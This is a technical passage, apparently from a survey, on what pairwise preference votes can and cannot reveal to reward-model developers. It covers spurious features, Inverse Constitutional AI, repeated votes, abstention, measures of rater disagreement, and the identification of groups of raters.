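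All three reward models in the comparison were given the rater's aim. The basic model takes the aim as an input alongside the text. The two-headed model computes one set of features from the text and scores them separately for each aim. The adversarial model is a two-headed model with an additional network that predicts the aim from the features. Training changes the features to make those predictions fail. The table shows accuracy on test pairs where the question did not match the aim.

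| Matching pairs in training | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model did best when training included some mismatched pairs. Without any, it did slightly worse than the basic model, and all three models performed close to chance. On matching test pairs, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 68.4% as the share of matching pairs in training went from 50% to 100%. A developer who tested only on data like the original would therefore see the model improve as it became less able to handle other combinations. Ordinary datasets make the problem harder because they don't record the rater's aim.

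### Principles extracted from votes

Some researchers extract lists of readable principles from votes to find out which qualities the votes favour. Unlike value profiles, which describe one rater, these lists usually describe a whole dataset. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start from the votes and search for a constitution that would reproduce them.

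A language model proposes rules that could explain each vote. The method groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, and asks the model which answer in each pair it would select under each rule. It then ranks the rules by the number of votes they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few, usually five, as the constitution. To test the constitution, the team has a language model vote on the pairs while following it, and counts how often its votes match the original ones.

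| Votes to reproduce | Agreement with a constitution | Agreement without one |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| AlpacaEval, human votes on chatbot answers | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| AlpacaEval with every vote reversed | 66.4% | 26.9% |

The constitutions clearly provided information about the synthetic and reversed votes. On the original AlpacaEval votes, GPT-4o's choices matched people's slightly more often without a constitution. Its default choices already reflect many of the same preferences, so 68.5% agreement is little evidence that the five listed principles are the ones that mattered.

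The ranking step also can't separate features that go together. If the more helpful answer were always the longer one, "select the more helpful answer" and "select the longer answer" would correctly predict exactly the same votes. Findeis and colleagues accept that quite different constitutions may perform equally well, and that a successful principle need not be one that the raters used. On AlpacaEval, three of six runs produced principles favouring verbose or redundant answers, yet one constitution favoured concise ones. Each run used a different sample of 65 pairs, so some of this variation may come from the samples.

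Two versions of the procedure also produced constitutions with nearly equal agreement. On the reversed AlpacaEval votes, constitutions built with a single prompt averaged 65.9%, and those built with the usual two prompts averaged 66.4%. These averages don't show how much the principles differed, and a test on 65 pairs has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, too large to separate constitutions of similar quality. In other tests, changing the procedure lowered agreement much more. Using a single prompt lowered it from 84.4% to 62.8% on a synthetic dataset with reversed preferences, and choosing rules at random instead of testing and ranking them lowered it from 66.4% to 40.8% on the reversed AlpacaEval votes.

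In another experiment, Findeis and colleagues investigated why a group of Prism raters from one region liked the model Mistral 7B. They selected 30 pairs in which the group had chosen Mistral's answer over another model's. The resulting constitutions reproduced 77% of these votes, compared with 58% without a constitution, and suggested that the group liked concise answers. But Mistral wrote the winning answer in every pair, so any trait that distinguishes its answers from other models' would predict the votes equally well. The team also tested the constitutions on the same 30 pairs used to generate them.

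### Features discovered in the answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, distinguish "measurable preferences", which are features that differ between the two answers in a pair, from "expressed preferences", which are features that predict the raters' votes. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, for example, we can't tell from the votes whether raters prefer secular or traditional values.

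To find the features, the method converts each answer into a list of numbers, subtracts one answer's list from the other's, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder describes each pair with a few active features, in this case about four out of 32. A language model names each feature from examples, and a logistic regression estimates each feature's effect on the votes, controlling for answer length.

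Across datasets, the average AUC for predicting votes was 0.672 with these features and 0.766 with a trained reward model. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Some of the lists therefore leave out a good part of what drives the votes.

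Two runs on HH-RLHF with different random seeds produced similar features, as did two different text embeddings. The autoencoder is trained on the answers without the votes, so this stability is not evidence that raters chose answers because of those features. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features cause the preferences.

They also compared their features with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten from each method on each of five datasets. When they put both lists into one regression, 34 of their 50 features and 21 of the 50 principles still predicted votes significantly, so each list contained information about the votes that the other lacked.

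In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. For instance, a user who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got advice to rent or buy second-hand. The raters may have disliked irrelevant advice, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even in answers to questions about it.

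Existing votes can sometimes separate two explanations. On LMArena, raters tended to vote against answers that avoided sexual content, which might have reflected a dislike of refusals. The effect remained when the team removed all pairs containing an explicit refusal. This check was possible because enough pairs varied in sexual content without a refusal. Similarly, controlling statistically for length works only if the other feature sometimes varies when length does not. In the example where $h = l$, both features are "measurable" by the team's definition, but no regression can separate their effects. Developers could look for such correlations before paying for votes, since finding the features requires only the answers.

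### Comparing reward models with similar accuracy

High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't rule out reliance on the wrong feature. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best reward models agree with annotated preferences 94% of the time on RewardBench and 84% on its successor, but that reward models can give different scores to equally good answers. Most benchmark pairs contain a better and a worse answer, so they don't test how a model scores equally good ones.

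A developer can train several reward models on the same votes, keep those with similar held-out accuracy, and compare how they rank unfamiliar answers. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained from the same language model on the same data. The variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of roughly 2. A difference of 2 between two answers' scores implies an 88% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. The models differed by more than constant offsets, but some of the spread could come from models that rank answers the same way with different confidence, so comparing rankings is safer than comparing scores. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they learned what raters wanted, because models with the same starting point may all rely on length if it is easier to learn.

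A developer can look for a small change that makes two models disagree, instead of testing many unfamiliar answers. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) develops this idea for causal models, where the goal is to find the smallest intervention that makes two candidates give different results. In the dataset pair from the first example, the winning answer has a value of 2 on both features and the losing answer has 1. Reward models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) agree about this pair until the developer shortens the winning answer by more than one unit without making it less helpful.

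*DynaCF* (2026) uses edits of this kind to test a single reward model, rewriting the chosen answer to neutralise features such as formatting, verbosity or tone while keeping the content. Let $m$ be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and $m'$ the same difference after the rewrite. The test records the change $|m - m'|$ and whether $m'$ is negative, which means the preference has flipped. If a rewrite shortens the winning answer above by two units, the difference stays at 1 for weights (1, 0), falls to 0 for (0.5, 0.5), and falls to −1 for (0, 1). When no valid rewrite exists, the method sets the sensitivity to zero. Pairs whose length and content can't be separated therefore appear stable, even though they are the most ambiguous.

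These comparisons show what the reward models learned but not which model matches the raters. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited preference data can't distinguish the true reward function from incorrect alternatives.

### Answer pairs that differ in one feature

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting votes on answers that differ in a single feature, much as Sap and colleagues did in choosing offensive posts with one feature each. In the first example, suppose raters choose the more helpful of two equally long answers 73% of the time when helpfulness differs by one unit. The logistic formula then gives $w_1 = 1$. If they split evenly between a long answer and an equally helpful short one, $w_2 = 0$. Comparing a short, helpful answer with a long, useless one separates the candidate weights faster, because their predictions for it range from 12% to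 88%, but interpreting the votes depends more on the linear formula. Votes on four answers, one for each combination of high or low helpfulness and high or low length, would also show whether the value of length depends on how helpful the answer is.

Language models can write such pairs cheaply. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) includes prompts for rewriting the lower-scoring answer so that it becomes the better one on a named attribute, or the higher-scoring answer so that it becomes the worse one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) creates pairs that differ mainly in one attribute that ought to matter, but warns that an edit can accidentally change other features. If an edit meant to add length also made an answer 0.3 units less helpful, raters who care only about helpfulness would choose the longer version 43% of the time, and the developer might conclude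 that they dislike length.

*Causal Rubrics* deals with unwanted features by adding pairs labelled as ties. It takes two answers written for one question, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them equal. This trains a reward model that had learned to favour bullet points not to reward them when the content is irrelevant. The method assigns the tie labels without asking raters, so the labels can make a reward model behave as its developer wants, but they don't show whether raters value bullet points. To find that out, the developer has to show raters these pairs and record their votes.

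Some features, such as completeness and brevity, are hard to separate because few answers have the combinations needed to tell them apart. The ambiguity is harmless as long as such answers never come up, but developers also use reward models to train chatbots. Training a chatbot to maximise a score with weights (0, 1) rewards long, useless answers, which the original dataset lacked.

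## One-off votes between two answers

Suppose a developer shows raters a crude answer that demeans nobody and a polite answer that demeans a group, and 70% choose the crude one. Each rater is anonymous, votes once and must pick one of the answers. The votes would look the same under at least three explanations. The first is that 70% of raters hold value set A, which objects to demeaning groups, and 30% hold value set B, which objects to crude language. The second is that every rater holds both value sets and chooses the crude answer 70% of the time. The third is that 40% of raters hold A and the other 60% mind neither answer and pick one at random.

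These explanations call for different responses. If the raters form two camps, giving everyone the crude answer disappoints 30% of them, so the developer has a reason to personalise. If 60% are indifferent and nobody prefers the polite answer, the developer can give everyone the crude one. More votes of the same kind would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

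### Direction, lasting disagreement and indifference

In the model of Saravanan and colleagues, a rater who sees a pair can prefer the first answer, prefer the second, or have no strict preference. The third category covers ties, refusals and answers that the rater can't compare. A rater of type $z$ has no strict preference with probability $a(z)$. The rater's lean, $m(z)$, is the probability of preferring the first answer minus the probability of preferring the second. It lies between −1 and 1, and its size can't exceed $1 - a(z)$. Raters without a strict preference flip a fair coin when they have to choose. Three quantities then describe the whole group of raters:

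$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}\big(m(z)\big), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(z)].$$

The first answer wins a share $(1+\mu)/2$ of the votes, where $\mu$ is the average direction, so a 70–30 vote means $\mu = 0.4$. Lasting disagreement, $\tau$, measures how much raters' leans differ. It is 0 when all raters have the same lean and 1 when half always choose one answer and half always choose the other. The share with no strict preference is $\alpha$.

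Lasting disagreement can come from how raters interpret the question. If some raters consistently take "better" to mean "more accurate" and others consistently take it to mean "more pleasant", $\tau$ will be positive even if they all value the same things.

### What the votes leave open

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices identify $\mu$ but allow every combination of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ that satisfies

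$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

The first half of the proof shows that no other combination is possible. A rater's lean $m(z)$ is at most $1 - a(z)$ in size, so averaging over raters gives $|\mu| \le 1 - \alpha$. Because the lean is between −1 and 1, its square is no larger than its size, so $m(z)^2 \le 1 - a(z)$. The average of $m(z)^2$ is $\mu^2 + \tau$, so averaging this inequality over raters gives the limit $\tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$.

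The second half constructs a group of raters for each permitted combination. If all raters are alike, each with lean $\mu$ and probability $\alpha$ of having no preference, then $\tau = 0$. $\tau$ is largest when a share $\alpha$ of raters never has a preference, a share $(1-\alpha+\mu)/2$ always prefers the first answer, and the rest always prefer the second. Mixing this group with the identical raters produces every value of $\tau$ in between without changing $\mu$ or $\alpha$.

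If $\mu = 0.4$, then $\alpha$ can range from 0 to 0.6, and $\tau$ from 0 to $0.84 - \alpha$. The explanations in the opening example lie on the edges of this region. If every rater wavers and chooses the crude answer 70% of the time, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are both 0. With two camps, the leans are 1 for 70% of raters and −1 for 30%. Their squares are all 1, so $\tau = 1 - 0.16 = 0.84$. With an indifferent majority, the leans are 1 for 40% of raters and 0 for 60%, so $\tau = 0.4 - 0.16 = 0.24$ and $\alpha = 0.6$.

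### Asking the same rater twice

A developer can measure lasting disagreement by asking some raters the same question again. Code a vote for the first answer as 1 and a vote for the second as −1. The product of two votes is 1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so the chance that votes $U$ and $V$ disagree is

$$P(U \ne V) = \frac{1 - \mathbb{E}[UV]}{2}.$$

Votes from two different raters are independent, and each has mean $\mu$, so the average product is $\mu^2$. When one rater votes twice, both votes have mean $m(z)$. If the rater answers afresh each time, the average product for that rater is $m(z)^2$, and over all raters it is $\mu^2 + \tau$. The two chances of disagreement are therefore

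$$D_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

The table applies these formulas to the 70–30 vote. It adds a fourth group, in which every rater is indifferent 60% of the time and otherwise chooses the crude answer.

| Raters | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Would abstain |
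|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| Two camps | 0.84 | 0 | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Indifferent majority | 0.24 | 0.6 | 42% | 30% | 60% |
| Everyone is often indifferent | 0 | 0.6 | 42% | 42% | 60% |

Two raters disagree 42% of the time in every row, because $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. With an indifferent majority, only the 60% of raters who flip coins can contradict themselves, and they do so half the time, so the overall rate of self-contradiction is 30%. The gap of 12 percentage points between the two rates is half of 0.24.

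Repeats do not determine $\alpha$, because the first and last rows have the same repeat results even though nobody is indifferent in the first and everyone is often indifferent in the last. A self-disagreement rate of 30% also does not imply that most raters are indifferent. If half the raters chose the crude answer 94.5% of the time and the other half chose it 45.5% of the time, the vote would still be 70–30 and raters would still contradict themselves 30% of the time, but nobody would be indifferent.

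The developer needs repeat votes from only some raters, but estimating $\tau$ for a single question takes many repeats. With an indifferent majority, 32 repeated pairs of votes give a standard error of about 0.16, two thirds of the true value of 0.24. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes about 340 pairs. The simplest estimate, which subtracts the squared average vote from the average product, is also too low by $(1-\mu^2)/n$ on average, where $n$ is the number of one-off votes. This bias is 0.042 for a 70–30 question with 20 such votes. Saravanan and colleagues give a correction that removes it.

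### Letting raters abstain

The share of raters who press an abstain button measures $\alpha$ directly. The developer can still compute $\mu$ by subtracting the share who choose the second answer from the share who choose the first. In the table, abstention separates the indifferent majority from the two camps, but it doesn't separate the two camps from raters who all waver. It also can't distinguish a group in which the same 60% are always indifferent from one in which everyone is indifferent 60% of the time. Repeats and abstention together identify all three quantities.

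Offering the abstain button on both occasions also shows whether the same people keep abstaining. If 60% of raters are always indifferent, 60% will abstain twice, but if everyone is indifferent 60% of the time, only 36% will. The two rounds also show whether raters who abstain more often lean differently when they do choose.

If raters have only one button for both "tie" and "can't compare", those who find the answers equally good are counted with those who can't compare them. Saravanan and colleagues show that this combined response identifies only the total, whereas separate responses identify the share of each. The distinction affects what to do next, because either answer will satisfy a rater who sees a tie, but a rater who can't compare a legal answer with a medical one may need a clearer question.

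The model assumes that raters abstain exactly when they have no strict preference. If a fifth of the raters in the two camps pressed the button to save effort, the developer would estimate $\alpha$ as 0.2 when the true value is 0. Some indifferent raters may also avoid the button because they think the developer wants an answer.

### Choosing what to do about disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues turn the estimates into a rule with three actions. If $\alpha$ is above a threshold, the developer asks again with a richer question or makes no decision. Otherwise, the developer personalises if $\tau$ is above its threshold and "denoises" if it isn't, treating the disagreement as noise and averaging it out.

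The rule was tested on 360 simulated questions, with both thresholds at 0.15. For a third of the questions, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ were both 0.02, so denoising was correct. For another third, $\tau$ was 0.35 and $\alpha$ was 0.02, so personalising was correct. For the rest, $\tau$ was 0.02 and $\alpha$ was 0.35, so asking again was correct. The three sets had the same values of $\mu$, which made their one-off votes indistinguishable. Each question received 512 one-off votes, between 2 and 64 pairs of repeated votes, and the same number of votes with an abstain option.

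With repeats alone, the rule could find the questions that called for personalising, but it confused those that called for asking again with those that called for denoising. With abstention alone, it could find the questions that called for asking again but couldn't separate the other two sets. It reliably found all three sets only when it had both. Much of this follows from the design. With neither, the rule always chose "denoise", so it was right a third of the time. It could never choose "ask again" with repeats alone or "personalise" with abstention alone, so in both cases it could be right on at most two thirds of the questions.

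The data were entirely synthetic, and the simulated raters followed the theorem's assumptions. The simulation therefore shows that the estimates work when those assumptions hold, but provides no evidence that real raters meet them. The paper also gives a formula for the number of votes needed to guarantee a 95% chance of choosing correctly on every question. For this simulation, the formula requires about 20,000 repeated pairs, 81,000 one-off votes and 1,300 votes with an abstain option for each question. Such worst-case guarantees usually require far more data than a method needs in practice, but they show that a developer can guarantee very little from a few dozen repeats.

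The rule can also lead to more work than necessary. With an indifferent majority, $\alpha$ is 0.6, so a developer following the rule would ask again. But if the developer only wants to choose between these two answers, the estimates are already enough, because 40% prefer the crude answer and nobody prefers the polite one.

### Unfair coins

The assumption that indifferent raters flip a fair coin favours the developer. Suppose that 30% of raters prefer the polite answer, 70% have no preference, and the indifferent raters always pick whichever answer is on the left. If the crude answer is always on the left, it wins 70–30 although nobody prefers it. In general, the average vote becomes

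$$b = \mu + c\,\alpha,$$

where $c$ is the chance that an indifferent rater picks the first answer minus the chance that they pick the second. If $c$ is unknown, a 70–30 vote is compatible with any $\mu$ from −0.3 to 0.7, so the votes no longer identify even the direction of people's preferences.

Repeating the question doesn't solve this problem by itself. Raters who always pick the answer on the left never contradict themselves, so they look like a group with a firm preference. The developer can fix this by randomising the left–right order every time a rater sees the pair. The crude answer would then win only 35% of the votes, and the indifferent raters would contradict themselves half the time. But random ordering doesn't help if indifferent raters favour a property of the answer itself, such as its length.

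*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how raters read pairs of responses before choosing, found no bias towards the first or second response across all votes (p = 0.593). Indifferent raters could still have a bias that affects too few votes to detect in the total, or some could favour the first response and others the second. The study also found more disagreement among raters who went back and forth between the responses at least twice, and interpreted this as indecision. Reading behaviour might therefore help a developer find pairs with a high $\alpha$ when the interface has no abstain button, although a rater may also go back and forth because the choice is difficult and important.

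### Memory and changes of mind

The formula for repeats assumes raters answer afresh the second time. Suppose every rater wavers, but half of them remember their first vote and repeat it. The self-disagreement rate then falls from 42% to 21%, so the developer mistakes uncertainty for lasting disagreement and estimates $\tau$ as 0.42 when it is really 0.

Changes of mind have the opposite effect. Suppose the raters form two camps, and 5% of all raters move in each direction between the two votes. Both votes are still 70–30, but 10% of raters contradict themselves, and the estimate of $\tau$ falls from 0.84 to 0.64. The developer would mistake some of the movement between camps for wavering.

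A long delay between repeats of a question reduces the effect of memory but gives people more time to change their minds, so it helps to use several delays. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), 1,410 participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, over five sessions with up to three days between them. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, so researchers can compare contradictions within a session, when people have had little time to change their minds, with contradictions between sessions, when they have had more time to forget. Two smaller experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), with 30 and 82 participants, repeated some kidney choices over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. Ten answers from one person contain more information than two, because five votes for one patient followed by five for the other suggest a change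 of mind, while votes that switch back and forth suggest wavering.

Ratings of chatbot responses give some evidence of how consistent people are. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. The average change was between 0.21 and 0.33 points, depending on the kind of similarity. Any change on this scale is at least one point, so at most 21% to 33% of the repeated ratings changed.

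Different annotators agreed much less. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. A large $\tau$ would produce this pattern, in which raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with one another. However, the annotators judged similarity rather than preference, so these figures can't be used to estimate $\tau$ for preference votes. Their lasting disagreement may also reflect different ideas of what "similar" means.

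*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a way to check consistency without asking the same question twice. If a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 and answer 2 to answer 3, they should also prefer answer 1 to answer 3. Remembering earlier votes is less of a problem because each question is new. But the check misses many inconsistent raters. Three votes can come out in eight ways, and only two form a cycle, so a rater who chooses at random passes 75% of the time. The same rater would pass a repeated question only 50% of the time. A rater with firm preferences can also fail every time, for example by judging one pair on accuracy and another on tone. The paper leaves empirical evaluation to future work.

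### From votes on pairs to rankings

When a dataset contains votes on many pairs, what it records is the chance that each answer beats the other. Pukdee and colleagues call this the conditional preference distribution, and it exists whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is correct. They prove that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce it exactly when every answer $y$ to a question $x$ has a positive number $h(x,y)$ such that

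$$\frac{P(y \succ y' \mid x)}{P(y' \succ y \mid x)} = \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}$$

for every pair in the data. One way to meet this condition is to draw the winning and losing answers independently, for example from a "good" and a "bad" text generator. The score of an answer is then the logarithm of its probability under the good generator divided by its probability under the bad one.

Lasting disagreement between raters can violate the condition even when each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, a third in the order 2, 3, 1, and a third in the order 3, 1, 2. Then answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1, each by two votes to one. The three ratios on the left are all 2, so their product is 8, but the product of the three ratios on the right is always 1. If each pair appears equally often, the best Bradley-Terry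 fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If one pair appears more often than the others, the fit matches that pair's result more closely and the other pairs' results less closely, so the scores depend partly on how often the developer chose to show each pair.

Even when the votes produce a clear ranking, it may not be the one the developer wants. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) considers a developer who wants to rank chatbots by their average utility to users, where utility lies between 0 and 1. For one user and one task, let $L$ be the utility of one chatbot minus that of another. The user votes for the first chatbot with probability $\sigma(\beta L)$, where $\beta$ sets how closely votes follow utility. Single votes from many users reveal the average of $\sigma(\beta L)$, but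 the ranking the developer wants depends on the average of $L$.

These averages can give opposite rankings. Suppose $\beta$ is 10, 60% of users prefer the first chatbot by 0.3, and 40% prefer the second by 0.9. The first chatbot wins 57% of the votes, but its average utility is lower by 0.18. The vote would be the same if every user preferred the first chatbot by 0.029, in which case it should rank higher. One vote per user isn't enough to tell these two populations apart, however many users vote.

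Repeated votes help because the developer learns more about how the chance of winning, $p$, varies between users. With one vote per user, the developer learns only the average of $p$. A second vote adds the average of $p^2$, which is the same information that identifies $\tau$, and $d$ votes give the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$. The difference in utility is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)/\beta$, which is not a polynomial in $p$, so two populations can share the first $d$ averages and still have opposite rankings.

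Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed for each user and task grows as $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two chatbots. Halving $\Delta$ therefore adds only a fixed number of repeats. It quadruples the number needed by an obvious alternative, which estimates $L$ for each user, limits the estimate to the range from −1 to 1, and averages over users. If a user's true difference is 1, the limit removes overestimates but not underestimates, so the average comes out too low, and adding users doesn't remove this bias.

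Better methods use the series

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The developer can estimate each term directly from $k$ repeats, since $p^k$ is the chance that the first chatbot wins $k$ votes in a row. The omitted terms shrink exponentially as $d$ grows. One version draws the number of repeats at random for each user and gives the later terms more weight to compensate for how rarely they appear. A few users must then answer many times, but the average number of repeats stays constant as $\Delta$ shrinks. In a synthetic test with five chatbots, this average was between 1 and 2.24.

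The method still needs many users, because the number of users and tasks required grows roughly as $1/\Delta^2$. It also assumes that $\beta$ is known and the same for everyone, and that repeated votes are independent. Existing votes include few repeats. A January 2024 dataset from LMArena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and a user's votes may not be about the same task or the same two chatbots. A developer who collects new votes could have both chatbots write fresh answers for each repeat. This would prevent users from simply repeating a remembered choice, but some of their contradictions would come from differences between the answers.

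## Finding groups of raters from their votes

Asking raters the same question repeatedly can show that they consistently disagree about one pair of answers, but not how the raters on each side would choose between other answers. A developer who wants to train a separate chatbot for each kind of rater needs to know which kinds exist and what each prefers. Even votes on many pairs of answers may not be enough to work this out, depending on how many answers raters compare at a time and whether the dataset records which votes came from the same person.

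### Three answers

Suppose raters compare a short answer $a$, a medium one $b$ and a long one $c$. In a polarised population, half the raters rank them $abc$ and half rank them $cba$. In a varied population, all six possible orders are equally common. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair of answers, so no number of pairwise votes can distinguish them. If raters pick the best of all three, nobody in the polarised population picks the medium answer, while a third of the varied population does.

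A rater who prefers $b$ to $c$ either ranks $b$ first or ranks $a$ above it. Therefore,

$$P(a \succ b \succ c) = P(b \succ c) - P(b \text{ is best of the three}).$$

This gives $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ for the polarised population and $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$ for the varied one. The same calculation works for the other five orders, so best-of-three choices and pairwise votes together determine how common each order is.

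### Four answers

That no longer holds with four answers. Let $a$ be accurate and formal, $b$ accurate and informal, $c$ inaccurate and formal, and $d$ inaccurate and informal. In a consistent population, half the raters rank them $abcd$ and half $badc$, so each rater prefers the same tone whether or not the answer is accurate. In a switching population, half rank them $abdc$ and half $bacd$, so each rater prefers one tone in accurate answers and the other in inaccurate ones.

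| What the developer observes | Consistent population | Switching population |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ chosen over $b$ | 50% | 50% |
| $c$ chosen over $d$ | 50% | 50% |
| Best of all four | $a$ 50%, $b$ 50% | $a$ 50%, $b$ 50% |
| Same rater chooses $a$ over $b$ and $c$ over $d$ | 50% | 0% |

For every menu, each answer is the favourite with the same frequency in both populations. If the menu contains $a$ or $b$, the rater's order of those two determines the favourite, and otherwise the order of $c$ and $d$ does. Rankings of any three answers don't distinguish the populations either. Only a ranking of all four, or two choices linked to the same rater, shows how raters' preferences between the accurate answers relate to their preferences between the inaccurate ones.

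Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, traces this example to a 1998 paper by Peter Fishburn. The example comes from the literature on random utility, which models choices as draws from a distribution of preference orders. Block and Marschak showed around 1960 that choices from every menu identify this distribution when there are at most three options. Later work, including a 1986 paper by Barberá and Pattanaik, established what choices reveal when there are more options. For each option, the choices determine what share of people rank exactly a given set of other options above it. In both populations above, half the raters place exactly $a$ and $b$ above $c$, and half place $a$, $b$ and $d$ above it.

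Turansick gives a test for whether another distribution would produce the same choices. The test is whether two orders in the population have the same set of options at the top but arrange both that set and the remaining options differently. If so, exchanging the lower parts of the two orders leaves every choice frequency unchanged. For example, it turns $abcd$ and $badc$ into $abdc$ and $bacd$. The two populations have no order in common, so a developer with unlinked choices can't tell which kinds of rater exist or how common they are.

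Linking a rater's votes requires only an anonymous identifier. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) similarly argues that observing the same person's choices from several menus of lotteries can improve identification, and that a few menus are enough if the possible preferences are suitably restricted.

### One choice from three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reach a more optimistic conclusion: one best-of-three choice per rater can be enough. They assume that a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features,

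$$r(x,y) = \beta^\top \psi(x,y),$$

where $\psi(x,y)$ lists the features of answer $y$ to question $x$ and $\beta$ lists the rater's weights. The goal is to find $f$, the distribution of $\beta$ across raters. If raters see answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the share who choose $y_1$ is

$$\int \frac{\exp(\beta^\top \psi(x,y_1))}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(\beta^\top \psi(x,y_i))}\, f(\beta)\, d\beta.$$

For two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model averaged over raters. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one pairwise vote per rater does not identify $f$. For example, if half the raters have weights $\beta$ and half have $-\beta$, the votes on every pair split 50–50, whatever $\beta$ is.

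Suppose the only feature is length, with values −1, 0 and 1 for the short, medium and long answers. In a mild population, half the raters give length a weight of 1 and half a weight of −1. In a strong population, the weights are 3 and −3. In both populations, votes on any pair of answers split evenly. But the medium answer wins a best-of-three choice with probability $1/(1 + e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta})$, where $\beta$ is the size of the weight. This is 24% in the mild population and 5% in the strong one.

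The general theorem comes from Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*. With infinitely many raters, one choice each from three or more answers identifies $f$ under these conditions:

- The moments of $f$ (the averages of the powers of the weights' size) don't grow too fast. The normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy this.
- Each answer's features can take every value in some region around zero.
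- Raters' weights are independent of the questions and answers they see.

The last condition is the unconfoundedness assumption from the causal reading of votes.

Linked pairwise votes can also separate the mild and strong populations. If each rater votes twice on the short and medium answers, without remembering the first vote, the two votes agree 61% of the time in the mild population and 91% in the strong one. The paper's proof covers only one vote per rater, though its abstract describes pairwise comparisons as insufficient with "finite user data".

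The developer can find one person's weights from many of that person's pairwise votes. For each pair, the log-odds of the vote equal the weighted sum of the feature differences, so the developer needs at least as many sufficiently different pairs as there are features. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this impractical for realistic reward models, which have very many features. The calculation also requires the probability of each vote, which the developer cannot determine from a single vote on a pair.

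### Why four answers do not contradict the theorem

The four-answer example allows any preference order, while the theorem assumes that scores are linear in known features. If those features are accuracy and formality, $a$ differs from $b$ exactly as $c$ differs from $d$. A rater who scores $a$ above $b$ must therefore also score $c$ above $d$. This assumption rules out the switching population, so the developer no longer has to distinguish it from the consistent one.

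Real raters might value formality differently depending on an answer's accuracy, for instance because a formal tone makes an inaccurate answer more misleading. The developer could allow for this with a third feature, accuracy multiplied by formality. But the first two features determine this product, so the three can't vary freely in a region around zero and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't cover reward models that learn their features from the votes.

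The linear assumption helps because we can learn something about many of a rater's choices from one of them. Suppose everyone gives accuracy a weight of 1, raters differ only in their weight $w$ on formality, and nobody makes mistakes. If raters choose between a formal answer and an informal one that is $t$ units more accurate, the share choosing the formal answer is the share with $w > t$. Varying $t$ therefore gives the whole distribution of $w$. When several weights are unknown, we can find the distribution of every weighted sum of them from votes on suitable pairs of answers. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, these distributions determine the joint distribution of the weights.

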